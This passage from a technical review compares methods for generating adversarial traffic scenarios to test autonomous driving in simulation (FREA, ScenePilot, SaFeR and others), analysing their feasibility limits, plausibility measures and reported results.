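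| Unconstrained | Reaching the conflict point | None | 37.5% |
| Fixed penalty | Reaching the conflict point | Loses up to 1 point per step | 11.25% |
| FREA | Reaching the conflict point | Switches to the feasibility advantage | 5.0% |

The *FREA* paper warns against comparing KING directly with the other three methods, which are policies trained in advance. KING searches each scene separately for a collision and stops when it finds one. The gap between 76.67% and 37.5% therefore doesn't measure the effect of replacing a collision objective with a goal.

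The other three rows are easier to compare. The fixed penalty alone removed 26 of the 32.5 percentage points, so most of the reduction came from giving the adversary any information about feasibility. The switching rule then cut the remaining rate by more than half. The rates before and after this change would correspond to nine and four crashes in 80 runs, or 27 and 12 in 240. If there were only 80 runs, chance could easily explain the difference.

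Theory also gives good reason to expect that the fixed penalty won't deter every attack that makes a crash unavoidable. The penalty takes away at most 1 point per step, while reaching the goal earns 15. Suppose the simulation runs at ten steps a second and the adversary makes a crash unavoidable 0.8 seconds before reaching the conflict point. The penalty is then at most 8 points, so the adversary still gains at least 7. As with Wachi's personal reward, the designer has to choose a weight, and the right weight depends on how long an unavoidable crash takes. The switching rule avoids this trade-off because it removes the goal-based advantage from the step at which the tested car leaves the region.

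A low collision rate alone does not show that an adversary is effective, because one that stays parked has a rate of zero. FREA's project page therefore also reports near misses, using measures that include time to collision and *post-encroachment time*, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. The unconstrained adversary came closest to the tested car on every map. FREA and the fixed-penalty version had similar near-miss results, and both produced more near misses than ordinary simulated traffic. FREA's collisions were the least severe. These results suggest that the switching rule made the attacks safer without weakening them much more than the fixed penalty did.

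The rule also applies when the tested car leaves the feasible region through its own fault, for example by taking a full second to react to the obstacle 25 m ahead. A tester would want to see that crash, but a moving adversary trained with FREA would by then have stopped learning to attack and, if training works as intended, would have learned to give way. Some of the missing crashes may therefore be real failures that the adversary helped the tested car avoid, which the collision rate doesn't show.

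### The pavement, the second attempt, the yellow line and the jam

FREA's published failure cases all involve behaviour that leaves the tested car a way out.

In one case, the adversary mounts the pavement. The feasibility limit concerns only whether the tested car can escape, and the reward counts distance to the goal. If that distance is measured in a straight line, the adversary earns reward sooner by cutting across the pavement than by following the road. Under KING's rules, by contrast, a run fails if the adversary leaves the road, but an unavoidable crash counts as a success.

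In another case, the adversary misses its chance to attack, then reverses to try again. Once a vehicle has overshot its goal, driving backwards brings it closer and earns reward. A slowly reversing car also gives the tested car enough time to stop, so the limit doesn't prevent the manoeuvre. A human driver who had missed a gap would normally drive on. The paper treats the manoeuvre as a failure, but the project page lists "Vehicle Reversing" among its representative scenarios, along with three vehicles that turn around.

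A third adversary crosses a solid yellow line. Neither the reward nor the limit includes traffic rules, and an adversary whose inputs don't include what road markings mean can't learn to obey them. This is the least serious of the four failures, since real drivers cross solid lines and a tested car should cope if it has room.

Finally, adversaries block junctions. By the definition of V, a car standing still behind an obstruction is perfectly safe, even if it never moves again. The limit therefore does not prevent blockages, and the adversary has a strong incentive to be at the conflict point. The adversaries in PAIN and ExamPPO blocked the road because their rewards encouraged it, and in FREA doing so is also one of the safest ways to attack.

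In *RIFT*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) later tested all three goal-based adversaries on other CARLA routes against two different drivers, the rule-based PDM-Lite and the learned PlanT. Keyu Chen led both the FREA and RIFT studies.

| Measure | Unconstrained | Fixed penalty | FREA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in the scenario per km | 14.0 | 21.4 | 30.4 |
| Runs in which adversaries blocked PDM-Lite | 30% | 20% | 20% |
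| Runs in which adversaries blocked PlanT | 43% | 50% | 57% |

The collision rates are in the opposite order to those in Town05. This may be partly because FREA's adversaries covered 18% less distance than those with the fixed penalty, which raises their rate per kilometre, but that alone would not explain a rate 42% higher.

More likely, most of these collisions did not involve the tested car. PDM-Lite drove the tested car in the runs reported in the first row, and in the matching evaluation it received a perfect infraction score against all three adversaries. A collision normally lowers that score. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the adversaries were mainly hitting other vehicles or objects. FREA's limit protects only the tested car, so an adversary can hit another road user without reducing feasibility.

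The blocking figures fit the jammed junction. They probably come from only ten routes, each driven three times, so the differences between the adversaries mean little. Still, FREA's adversaries stopped PlanT from completing its route in more than half of the runs. The imitation model that RIFT starts from also blocked PlanT in 47% of runs without any adversarial training, so PlanT itself may be responsible for some of the blocking.

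The fixed-penalty adversary also often drove off the road, spending 8.6% of its time there, compared with 0.36% for vehicles trained with RIFT, which start from an imitation model and follow a planned route along the road. In their talk, Chen, Lei and colleagues had already acknowledged unnatural behaviour and a lack of common sense. They proposed replacing goals with routes, modelling drivers' behaviour and adding traffic rules.

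### How far to trust the learned region

FREA's guarantee is only as good as the estimated region, and the *FREA* paper reports that the estimate was unstable under different training settings.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose h is −1 when the cars are far enough apart and a large number M when they are too close. In some state, half of the recorded drivers braked and escaped, so their action scores −1. The other half carried on and crashed, which scores M if we ignore discounting. An escape clearly exists, so the true value is −1. The lopsided loss instead gives V = −τ + (1 − τ)M:

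| τ | M = 3 | M = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | −0.8 | −0.15 |

A positive number means that the program treats the state as one the car cannot escape. The same state, with the same recordings, can be classified differently if τ or M changes. *SaFeR*, which later learned its own region by the same method from another 300,000 interactions, used τ = 0.8, M = 16 and a distance limit of 0.3. With those values, a state like this one counts as feasible only if more than 80% of the recorded actions led to an escape. Raising τ brings V closer to the score of the best recorded action, but it also makes the result depend on fewer examples and more sensitive to errors in their scores.

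If the learned feasible region is too small, the adversary stops attacking too early and the test is too easy. If the region is too large, unavoidable crashes are counted as fair. The second error is harder to notice, because training steers the adversary towards states that are inside the learned region and bring it close to its goal, so it will tend to find states that the region wrongly includes.

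FREA's own measures of feasibility, the *infeasible ratio* and *infeasible distance*, can't reveal such errors. They describe how much of the tested car's driving falls outside the region, but they use the same learned function that guided the adversary in training. If that function classifies a hopeless state as safe, the measures will contain the same error. FREA did better on these measures than the fixed-penalty version, which produced many infeasible events. This shows that the switching rule kept the adversary closer to the learned boundary, but the boundary itself may be in the wrong place. The RSS reward of Corso and colleagues had the same problem, since it also used one measure for both training and evaluation.

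The collision rate is the stronger evidence that FREA restrains its adversary, because it does not depend on the learned function. The project page's evidence for the boundary's location is a set of pictures showing the learned region in a few selected scenes. A better check would start the simulation from states just inside the boundary and let a competent driver try to escape, as Hanselmann and colleagues did with KING's scenes. If that driver often crashed, the region would be too large.

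## ScenePilot and SaFeR: feasibility limits combined with other signals

FREA's limit depends only on whether the tested car can still escape. It does not account for how likely the car's software is to fail, and it does not stop the adversary from reversing or mounting the pavement. Two systems from 2026 combine a feasibility limit with a second signal. ScenePilot adds a learned estimate of the tested car's risk of crashing, and SaFeR adds a model of ordinary traffic.

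ScenePilot searches for what Ruan and colleagues call the boundary band, the situations in which the tested car could physically avoid a crash but its software fails to. The earlier example, in which a car takes one second to react to an obstacle 25 m ahead, is in this band.

### One score for physics, another for the software

The physical score, σ, starts from the safe distances of RSS. Those distances include a response time and assume cautious braking, so an adversary that respected them would avoid many useful near misses. Ruan and colleagues therefore assume that everyone reacts instantly and brakes as hard as possible. For two vehicles travelling in the same direction, with r behind f, the distance needed is

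$$D=\max\left[\frac{v_r^2}{2a_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_f},\;\frac{(v_r-v_f)^2}{2(a_r-a_f)}\right]$$

where v is speed and a is the hardest braking. The first term compares stopping distances. The second is there because the vehicles can touch before either has stopped. Suppose the rear car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², and the front car travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Both need 25 m to stop, so the first term is zero, but the rear car gains 8.3 m on the front car before their speeds match. For vehicles approaching each other, the two stopping distances are added together. Similar formulas cover sideways movement.

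The score combines the lengthwise axis x and the sideways axis y:

$$\sigma=1-\sqrt{\left(\frac{[D_x-g_x-l_x]_+}{D_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{[D_y-g_y-l_y]_+}{D_y}\right)^2}$$

Here g is the actual gap. The allowance l is how far the vehicles could move apart on one axis before they make contact on the other. Each fraction is the missing share of the needed distance. A negative σ is supposed to mean that no braking or steering can prevent a collision.

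The second score, φ, comes from a small neural network that estimates the tested car's risk from six numbers describing the encounter. At each step, training moves the estimate towards

$$y_t=\mathbb{1}_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\hat\Phi(s_{t+1})+\gamma F(s_{t+1})-F(s_t)$$

With γ at 0.95 and ten steps a second, a certain crash contributes about 0.6 to the risk if it is one second away and about 0.36 if it is two seconds away. F is the inverse of the distance to the adversary. It gives the network a training signal before many crashes have occurred, and the program adds F back to the network's output to recover the risk.

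The network can't make this correction when the vehicles are close but safe, because it would have to output a negative number to cancel F, and its output can't go below zero. If distance is in metres, any adversary within 1 m therefore gets the maximum risk score, even beside a parked car. So φ partly rewards closeness, as many simpler adversarial rewards do.

### Putting feasibility first at each step

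The adversary tries to maximise risk while keeping σ above a threshold ε. Training cycles through eight values of ε from 0 to 0.35, changing the value every 100 episodes and saving a separate version of the adversary for each. A higher ε requires attacks to stay further from the physical limit. In the scenarios for which Ruan and colleagues give figures, 37.6% of training runs ended in a collision when ε was below 0.1, 10.7% when it was between 0.2 and 0.3, and none when it was 0.35.

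Penalising the adversary when its average σ is too low can fail to enforce such a threshold, because an average can hide the few frames that decide a crash. Suppose a run has 100 steps, with σ at 0.9 for the first 95 and at −1 for the last five. The average is about 0.8, far above any threshold ScenePilot uses, yet the tested car had no escape for the last half second. Discounting makes this worse because it gives the least weight to the final frames, which are the decisive ones. Averaging over a batch can also hide one run with no escape among many harmless ones, which is the objection Zheng and colleagues make to soft constraints.

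ScenePilot instead chooses between two advantages at every step:

$$A=\begin{cases}A_\sigma & \text{if } \sigma_t<\varepsilon \text{ or } \sigma_{t+1}<\varepsilon\\ A_\phi & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When σ is below the threshold now or at the next step, the adversary learns only to restore feasibility. Otherwise, it learns to raise the risk. FREA's rule has the same form, but its feasibility term scores the tested car's action, while ScenePilot's A_σ scores the adversary's own action. ScenePilot's adversary can therefore learn which of its moves make it possible again for the tested car to escape.

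Ruan and colleagues did not compare this rule with an average penalty. The closest test is *FREA*'s comparison of its switching rule with a fixed penalty for infeasible steps, which the adversary can offset by reaching its goal. On the map Town02, the collision rate was 30.0% with no limit, 24.3% with the fixed penalty and 5.7% with switching. If these percentages come from 70 runs each, as they appear to, there were 17 crashes with the fixed penalty and four with switching, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the fixed penalty was small, and a larger one might have done better.

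The step-by-step rule doesn't guarantee feasible moves either. It changes what the adversary learns from during training, but nothing stops the trained adversary from making an infeasible move.

### Results on SafeBench

Ruan and colleagues tested ScenePilot on SafeBench, a set of eight traffic situations in CARLA with ten routes each. They trained a separate adversary on each route against a car driven by the reinforcement-learning algorithm SAC, then kept the ten most dangerous runs. They replayed these runs with three cars, each trained with a different algorithm. ChatScene was the strongest of the seven other generators they compared with ScenePilot.

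| Tested car | ScenePilot | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 94.6% | 82.5% |
| PPO | 88.5% | 81.1% |
| TD3 | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Mean collision rate | 89.3% | 83.1% |

ScenePilot's lead is largest against the car it trained on and disappears against TD3, as one would expect of a method that looks for the weaknesses of particular software. The figures describe selected runs, so they don't show how often the adversary causes a crash in general.

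The driving software in all three tested cars received only four inputs: the distance to the next waypoint, the car's speed, its rate of turn, and whether there was a vehicle in front. It could not detect an adversary approaching from the side, so many of these crashes may reflect only that limitation.

In a second experiment, which included better drivers, Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left-turn cases against CARLA's autopilot and replayed them with seven drivers. The autopilot crashed in 11% of cases, compared with 9% of cases generated by KING. TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, crashed in 16%, compared with 4% for KING's cases. AIM-BEV, a learned planner that receives information directly from the simulator, crashed in 15%, compared with 0%. ScenePilot therefore finds failures in more capable software, but far less often than the headline figure suggests.

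Ruan and colleagues also counted the frames with a negative σ before each collision, leaving out the final 0.8 seconds, when they consider a crash unavoidable. ScenePilot had a much lower share of these physically invalid frames than ChatScene, though they report this only in a graph. The comparison favours ScenePilot because its adversary trained on σ. The cut-off would also exclude almost all of the frames in the earlier example of an unavoidable crash, where an obstacle appears 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, because the whole event lasts about 0.8 seconds.

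Ghazal and colleagues used a separate measure and found that most of ChatScene's crashes were unavoidable at 60 mph but avoidable at 48 mph. Whether ChatScene mostly produces unavoidable crashes therefore seems to depend on the test.

The ablation used each score alone as a limit, with an attack based on time to collision. *Coverage* is the share of cells, in a 40 by 40 grid of φ and σ values, that contain at least one physically feasible frame from the failure cases.

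| Version | Red-light running: collisions / coverage | Right turn: collisions / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk only | 37% / 0.096 | 12% / 0.183 |
| Limit on σ only | 75% / 0.084 | 74% / 0.133 |
| ScenePilot | 93% / 0.209 | 91% / 0.351 |

The combination clearly produced more collisions and a wider range of scores. But in ScenePilot the adversary tries to raise the risk score, whereas in the ablation the score limits the attack. The ablation also doesn't report a rate of invalid frames, so it doesn't show how many unavoidable crashes σ removes.

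### What the physical score leaves open

Ruan and colleagues assume that the tested car reacts instantly and brakes as hard as it can, but they set its maximal braking at only 3 m/s², less than half of what a car can achieve on a dry road. The table shows the distance needed to stop for a stationary obstacle under three standards. The UN driver is the careful driver that Xiao and colleagues used in their replays, here assumed to brake at full strength as soon as it reacts.

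| Standard | Reaction time | Braking | From 6 m/s | From 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScenePilot | None | 3 m/s² | 6.0 m | 37.5 m |
| Ghazal and colleagues | None | 6.5 m/s², plus a 1.5 m margin | 4.3 m | 18.8 m |
| UN driver | 0.75 s | 6 m/s² | 7.5 m | 30.0 m |

Above 9 m/s, ScenePilot's idealised driver needs more room to stop than the UN's careful human driver. For a car travelling at 15 m/s with an obstacle 25 m ahead, σ is negative, although the car would stop with 9 m to spare if it braked at 7 m/s². The score therefore rules out some of the crashes a tester wants. The idealised driver's low braking rate matters less at town speeds, such as the 6 m/s used in *FREA*'s experiments, which also build on SafeBench.

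The allowance for steering is also incomplete. It applies only when the vehicles are also closing sideways, so the formula ignores an empty lane beside a stationary car straight ahead. When the allowance does apply, it doesn't account for a wall or a third vehicle in the way. It is also unclear how the formula handles overlap. Read literally, it gives a negative σ for any vehicle straight ahead, however distant, because the sideways gap is negative. The program presumably counts that gap as zero.

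A more serious problem is that σ is calculated as if the adversary also brakes. If two cars approach head-on at 10 m/s each, the published settings require a gap of about 29 m. At 30 m, σ therefore shows no shortfall in the lengthwise gap, but if the adversary keeps going, it will hit the tested car even after that car has stopped, and only steering could prevent the crash. Assuming that both drivers respond properly is reasonable in RSS, but not when the adversary is trained to cause failures.

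σ doesn't depend on whether the adversary drives naturally or legally, so it doesn't penalise weaving or driving on the wrong side of the road as long as the gaps are large enough. SafeBench's other measures don't cover this either, because its counts of red-light violations, lane departures and harsh movements all concern the tested car.

### Does FREA's boundary depend on the driver?

Ruan and colleagues say they needed a new physical score because FREA's feasible region depends on the tested car's controller. In a summary for general readers, they complain that some methods "focus too much on the weakness of one particular driving system".

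This misdescribes FREA's definition, which covers all possible driving policies, so changing the tested car's software doesn't change the region.

FREA's estimate of the feasible region, however, depends on the drivers in its training data. Of the 300,000 interactions from which FREA learned the region, 200,000 came from a single expert driver and 100,000 from CARLA's rule-based behaviour agent. The estimate is likely to miss an escape that neither driver tried, and it may miss one that they found only sometimes. By the earlier calculation for states with mixed outcomes, FREA's published settings (τ = 0.9 and M = 18) class such a state as feasible only if at least two thirds of the recorded actions lead to safety. Clumsier drivers would therefore have produced a smaller region. The expert that supplied most of the data also drove the tested car in FREA's main experiments.

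*FREA* reports one relevant test, in which adversaries trained against one car attacked another. The table gives collision rates for the expert and for PlanT.

| Adversary | Trained against | Town05: expert / PlanT | Town02: expert / PlanT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Expert | 36% / 61% | 40% / 70% |
| Unconstrained | PlanT | 26% / 45% | 21% / 51% |
| FREA | Expert | 4% / 10% | 9% / 10% |
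| FREA | PlanT | 5% / 9% | 14% / 17% |

Changing the training opponent moved the unconstrained adversary's rates by 10 to 19 percentage points and FREA's by at most 7. *FREA* calls this remarkable stability, but FREA's rates in Town02 rose by more than half in relative terms, so the small changes in percentage points partly reflect low starting rates. The test also used the same learned region throughout. Settling the dispute would require re-estimating that region from other drivers' data and checking whether its boundary moves.

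The objection therefore applies to FREA's estimate but not to its definition. ScenePilot relies on a few constants instead of recorded drivers. The constants are easier to inspect and correct, but σ is computed from one pair of vehicles at one moment, while a learned region can in principle account for how an encounter develops and for other traffic.

### SaFeR: choosing among likely moves

*SaFeR* uses the same kind of learned region as FREA and adds protection against unnatural driving, which both FREA and ScenePilot lack. It represents driving as *motion tokens*, each of which pairs an acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s² with a turn rate between −1.5 and 1.5 radians per second. Each quantity has 63 possible values, which gives 3,969 tokens. A neural network trained on Waymo recordings assigns a probability to each token, given the map and the traffic so far, much as a language model assigns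 probabilities to the next word in a text.

Every half second, the program takes the 20 most probable tokens for the adversary and calculates where each would put it. It then picks the token with the lowest loss:

$$L(w)=\begin{cases}d(w) & \text{if } V_h\le 0\\ V_h+50 & \text{if } V_h>0\end{cases}$$

where d(w) is the resulting distance to the tested car and V_h is the learned feasibility value of the resulting state. Among moves that leave the tested car an escape, the adversary takes the one that brings it closest. The added 50 puts the moves that leave no escape behind all of these, at least when the vehicles are within 50 m of each other. If every candidate leaves no escape, the program picks the least bad one. FREA's adversary learns from its limit during training and may ignore it afterwards, whereas SaFeR applies its limit to every choice.

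The SaFeR experiments used 1,000 scenes from the Waymo recordings. The collision rate comes from runs in which the tested car replays its recorded path. The *solution rate* comes from runs in which a learned planner, DiffusionPlanner, drives the tested car and tries to avoid the crash. The last two columns compare the adversary's speeds and accelerations with the recorded ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Of the other generators, ReGentS optimises trajectories by gradient steps and Adv-BMT generates them backwards in time.

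| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 0.259 | 0.614 |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 | 0.566 |
| SafeSim | 61.6% | 54.9% | 0.197 | 0.508 |
| Adv-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 | 0.603 |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |

SaFeR also had the highest solution rate on 1,000 scenes from nuPlan, another collection of recorded traffic, at 80.1% against 69.1% for FREA.

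These solution rates are better evidence than ScenePilot's count of invalid frames, because a planner had to get through the scenes. But DiffusionPlanner also supplied 100,000 of the 300,000 interactions from which SaFeR learned its region. The region may therefore favour the kinds of escape DiffusionPlanner is good at, and an unrelated planner might have solved fewer scenes. DiffusionPlanner's failures in the remaining 13.5% of scenes could be due to unavoidable crashes or to real weaknesses in the planner.

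### Which part of SaFeR prevents which fault

The ablations, again on the Waymo scenes, separate the parts of the method more cleanly than ScenePilot's do.

| Version | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaFeR (20 tokens) | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| No feasibility limit | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.187 | 0.501 |
| 10 tokens | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
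| 50 tokens | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 tokens | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

The feasibility limit deals with unavoidable collisions. It raised the solution rate by 34 percentage points and lowered the collision rate by less than seven points. It hardly affected how natural the accelerations were, which supports treating unavoidable collisions and unnatural accelerations as separate faults.

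Restricting the adversary to likely tokens addresses unnatural driving. Going from 20 tokens to 50 tripled the speed divergence and added only three points to the collision rate, but with 10 tokens the attack almost disappeared. Such a short list may leave the adversary little choice because the tokens are very finely spaced. A block of four by five neighbouring tokens covers only about 0.5 m/s² of acceleration and 0.2 radians per second of turning. The right number of tokens probably depends on the spacing, and the designer has to find it by experiment, much like the weights in earlier methods.

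A fixed number of tokens is also a crude limit on probability. When the traffic model is almost certain what a driver will do, the twentieth most likely token may be very unlikely. An adversary that takes an unusual token every half second can also produce a very unusual run, just as small departures can add up when a penalty applies only to single actions.

SaFeR also relies on the restriction to prevent much of the impossible motion. It moves vehicles with a bicycle model, but its vocabulary includes turns that no car could make at speed. At 15 m/s, turning at 1.5 radians per second requires a sideways acceleration of 22.5 m/s², well above what ordinary tyres can provide. Such a token stays off the list only because its probability is low.

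The published examples include a parked vehicle that pulls out just as the tested car approaches, the kind of danger that STRIVE had difficulty producing. A model of ordinary traffic can evidently generate at least some of these cases when the search takes one short step at a time.

SaFeR has no rule about traffic law or blame. In two of its examples, the adversary does not yield at a junction and cuts across the tested car's path. *SaFeR* reasonably presents this as a common cause of real accidents, and the feasibility limit is meant to ensure that the tested car can still respond. But if a crash follows, a tester who needs to know who was at fault would have to check separately.

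## How the defences compare, and whether plausible attacks make safer cars

SaFeR used separate parts of its method to deal with unavoidable collisions and unnatural driving, and the table sorts the main defences by the same two problems. A *penalty* lowers the adversary's score, and a *limit* rules out an action. A *search* restriction confines the adversary to driving that a traffic model would produce. A *training rule* changes what the adversary learns from but doesn't restrict it afterwards, and a *check* discards or labels crashes after the search.

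| Defence | Impossible motion | Unnatural driving | Rule-breaking or blame | Unavoidable collision | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the adversary's own driving | – | Penalty | Penalty | – | Ramming from behind when the penalty was small |
| Fixed role and action limits (Kuutti and colleagues) | Limit | – | Limit | Limit | Repeated hard acceleration and braking on an open road |
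| Adaptive stress testing | Limit | Penalty | – | – | Pedestrians who walked into a stopped car |
| Rules of blame | – | – | Penalty | Penalty, in Dynasto | In AED, before filtering, 62% of runs were accidents that did not count against the tested car |
| CARS | Search | Search | – | Check | 11% of crashes that a careful driver could not avoid by braking |
| STRIVE | Limit | Search | Penalty | Check | Driving off the road, and crashes avoidable only with foresight |
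| SAGE | Penalty | Penalty | Training rule | – | Hitting objects in about 7% of runs |
| Imitation reward (Hao and colleagues) | – | Penalty | – | – | Steering values of up to 1.64 radians |
| Recorded frequencies (Feng and colleagues) | – | Search | – | – | Lane changes completed in one second |
| FREA | Limit | – | – | Training rule | Mounting the pavement, reversing to attack again, jamming junctions |
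| ScenePilot | – | – | – | Training rule | Some frames with no escape by its own score |
| SaFeR | Search | Search | – | Limit | Failing to yield, and 13.5% of scenes that a planner could not solve |

The methods did nothing to prevent much of the behaviour in the last column, such as the impossible steering of Hao and colleagues' adversary. Most of the rest occurred despite a penalty or a training rule. Only STRIVE addresses all four faults, but it does not rule out any of the last three while it searches.

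### Why plausibility scores from different papers do not line up

Each common measure covers only part of the problem. Limits on acceleration and jerk catch motion that no vehicle could make but miss absurd behaviour at low speeds. Off-road rates depend on an accurate map. Statistical distances from recorded driving compare the overall distribution of speeds or accelerations but not their timing, so a car that brakes as often and as hard as a human driver, but always at the wrong moment, would get a perfect score.

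The same generator can also score very differently in two papers. In SaFeR's tests, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between Adv-BMT's driving and Waymo recordings was 0.251 for speed and 0.603 for acceleration. Kim and Choi, who also used this measure and Waymo recordings, obtained 0.239 and 0.302. The result depends on how finely researchers divide speeds and accelerations into bins, how often they sample the motion and which scenes they use. The reported acceleration divergences of 0.098 for Kim and Choi's own method, COSTER, and 0.499 for SaFeR's adversary therefore don't show that COSTER's driving is five times closer to human driving.

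Off-road rates have the same problem. In one 2026 evaluation of simulated traffic, about 17% of the real vehicles in the recorded data counted as off the road after eight seconds. COSTER's adversaries left the road in 10.2% of cases by Kim and Choi's measure. If the two figures were compared directly, the adversaries would appear to stay on the road more often than real drivers.

Measures of feasibility can disagree even within one paper. *FREA* reports the *infeasible ratio*, the share of states leading up to a crash in which the tested car could not have avoided it, and the *infeasible distance*, the gap between the cars when the crash first became unavoidable. Lower is better for both. In Town05, KING did worse than the unconstrained adversary on the ratio (66% against 36%) but better on the distance (7.5 m against 10.6 m). FREA had the lowest values, 31% and 6.3 m. Both measures cover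 only runs that end in a collision, so if there were 80 runs, FREA's values are based on just four crashes.

Human judgement could catch some of what these measures miss, but researchers have used it sparingly. AED and Dynasto used it only to tune the method.

### A speed score inflated by stalled cars

A measure can also count a defect as a success. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a model of ordinary traffic, without adversaries, in which a user can adjust each vehicle's driving on four scales: safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. The score on each scale is the negative of a sum of penalties. The speed score penalises movement, so it rises as a vehicle slows and is highest when it stands still.

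When the researchers turned up the speed setting, an early version of the model gained 51.3 points and the final version gained 8.15. The early version's larger gain was a misleading sign of responsiveness, because the model had mostly stopped its vehicles. About 76% of them moved less than 0.1 m per time step, and average speed fell to 61% of the recorded speed. In the final version, vehicles kept 94.7% of the recorded speed.

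The share of stalled vehicles would not have shown the difference clearly. It was 65.1% in the final version, only 2.1 percentage points higher than with no adjustment, presumably because many recorded vehicles are parked or queuing. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score alongside several physical checks. They describe the stalling as reward hacking, although they trained the model to reproduce recorded driving, not to maximise the score.

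The effect of their road-keeping setting depended heavily on how they measured it. Turning it up raised the score by 0.61 when they compared each vehicle with what was usual for its scene. The score fell by 0.12 when they directly measured driving off the road or near its edge, and did not change when they measured distance from the lane centre.

Adversaries can benefit from similar gaps. For example, the nearly stationary ExamPPO adversary would score well on jerk and off-road measures for most of the run.

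### What CAT, SEAL and Adv-BMT still produce

Researchers can apply the same measures to every method within a single study. Kim and Choi compared COSTER with CAT, SEAL and Adv-BMT. CAT and SEAL redirect a vehicle already in the scene. Adv-BMT adds a new vehicle and works backwards from a collision, as COSTER does, but places the vehicle at random. Kim and Choi also built two hybrids of COSTER and Adv-BMT.

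| Generator | Adversary left the road | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence | Scenes that yielded a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 12.3% | 0.278 | 0.237 | 8.9% |
| SEAL | 19.1% | 0.283 | 0.242 | 8.7% |
| Adv-BMT | 62.3% | 0.239 | 0.302 | 61.2% |
| COSTER | 10.2% | 0.249 | 0.098 | 74.1% |
| Random position, COSTER's motion model | 51.8% | 0.245 | 0.115 | 63.5% |
| COSTER's position, Adv-BMT's motion model | 19.4% | 0.244 | 0.286 | 71.8% |

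Adv-BMT has the worst off-road rate but the best speed score, which is possible because a car can cross a verge at an ordinary speed. The hybrids show that most of the off-road driving comes from the random starting position, since a model trained on normal traffic cannot generate a sensible path to a place where no car would be. They also show that the unnatural accelerations come mainly from Adv-BMT's motion model.

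In the published examples, CAT and SEAL send vehicles off the map, and SEAL's adversary once fails to react properly to the tested car's movement. Adv-BMT produces incoherent paths from impossible starting positions in one example and ignores the surrounding traffic in another. Kim and Choi chose these examples themselves, so the examples show that the faults persist but not how common they are.

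COSTER's adversaries stayed on the road only slightly more often than CAT's, and one in ten still left the road. CAT and SEAL found crashes in fewer than 9% of scenes, so their figures may cover a different set of scenes. Kim and Choi did not measure whether the tested car could have escaped. In the SaFeR experiments, a planner solved only 32% of Adv-BMT's scenes.

### Why escape should matter for training

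Developers also use adversaries to train the tested car, and an unavoidable crash may harm that training as well as waste time. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Attacks to Curricula* that if the car receives the same large penalty whether it brakes, swerves or carries on, it learns nothing about which action is best, and may learn only to drive timidly. They add that the car can learn just as little from a natural-looking attack, since that too may be unavoidable.

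*FREA* tests this argument most cleanly. It trained three versions of a car with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm: one in ordinary simulated traffic, one against the unconstrained adversary and one against FREA's own. The table shows how often each crashed after training.

| Car trained against | Town05, ordinary traffic | Town05, FREA attacks | Town02, ordinary traffic | Town02, FREA attacks |
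|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 11% | 39% | 39% | 79% |
| Unconstrained adversary | 17% | 36% | 40% | 79% |
| FREA | 3% | 31% | 40% | 73% |

The two adversaries pursue the same goal for the same reward, so if nothing else differed, the feasibility limit explains the difference between the last two rows. More natural driving cannot explain it, because FREA has no model of natural driving. In ordinary Town05 traffic, training against the unconstrained adversary made the car worse, while training against FREA made it better. If each figure comes from 100 runs, as the whole percentages suggest, chance variation between test runs is unlikely to explain a gap between 17% and 3%. The paper does not show how much the results would vary with retraining.

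The FREA-trained car also drove more slowly, taking 75 seconds to finish a Town05 route, against 68 for the car trained in ordinary traffic. Caution may therefore account for some of the improvement. The FREA-trained car left 1% of the route unfinished, against 4% for the other car, so it had not simply learned to stop.

In Town02, the benefit disappeared in ordinary traffic. The FREA-trained car did somewhat better under FREA's attacks, but it had been trained on them. *FREA* presents the experiment as evidence that its attacks make cars more robust. The Town05 results support this claim, but the Town02 results mostly do not.

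### ScenePilot's larger but less certain gain

Ruan and colleagues report a much bigger improvement. They took a car already trained with the SAC algorithm and trained it further on dangerous scenes from ScenePilot or from ChatScene. Its collision rate on test scenes fell from 85.4% to 7.2% with ScenePilot and to 13.4% with ChatScene. They trained a separate car for each of eight traffic situations, training on eight routes and testing on two others.

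The average hides a mixed result:

| Situation | Before | After ChatScene | After ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on a straight road | 95% | 5% | 20% |
| Obstacle while turning | 85% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Lane change | 77.5% | 55% | 12.5% |
| Red-light running | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| Left turn | 85% | 40% | 7.5% |
| Other three situations | 85–94% | 0% | 0% |

ScenePilot's lead comes from lane changes and left turns. In the other six situations, the ChatScene cars crashed less often, in about 2% of runs compared with 6% for the ScenePilot cars.

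Most of the fall from 85.4% is weak evidence about the effect of plausibility. Generators had produced the test scenes to be dangerous, and as with KING's scenes, extra training on ordinary driving alone might have prevented many of the crashes. Ruan and colleagues did not include a car trained that way, or one trained against ScenePilot without its feasibility limit. The comparison with ChatScene is fairer, but the two generators differ in many other ways. The test scenes also came from a pool that included scenes from both generators, so each car faced some attacks of the kind it had trained on.

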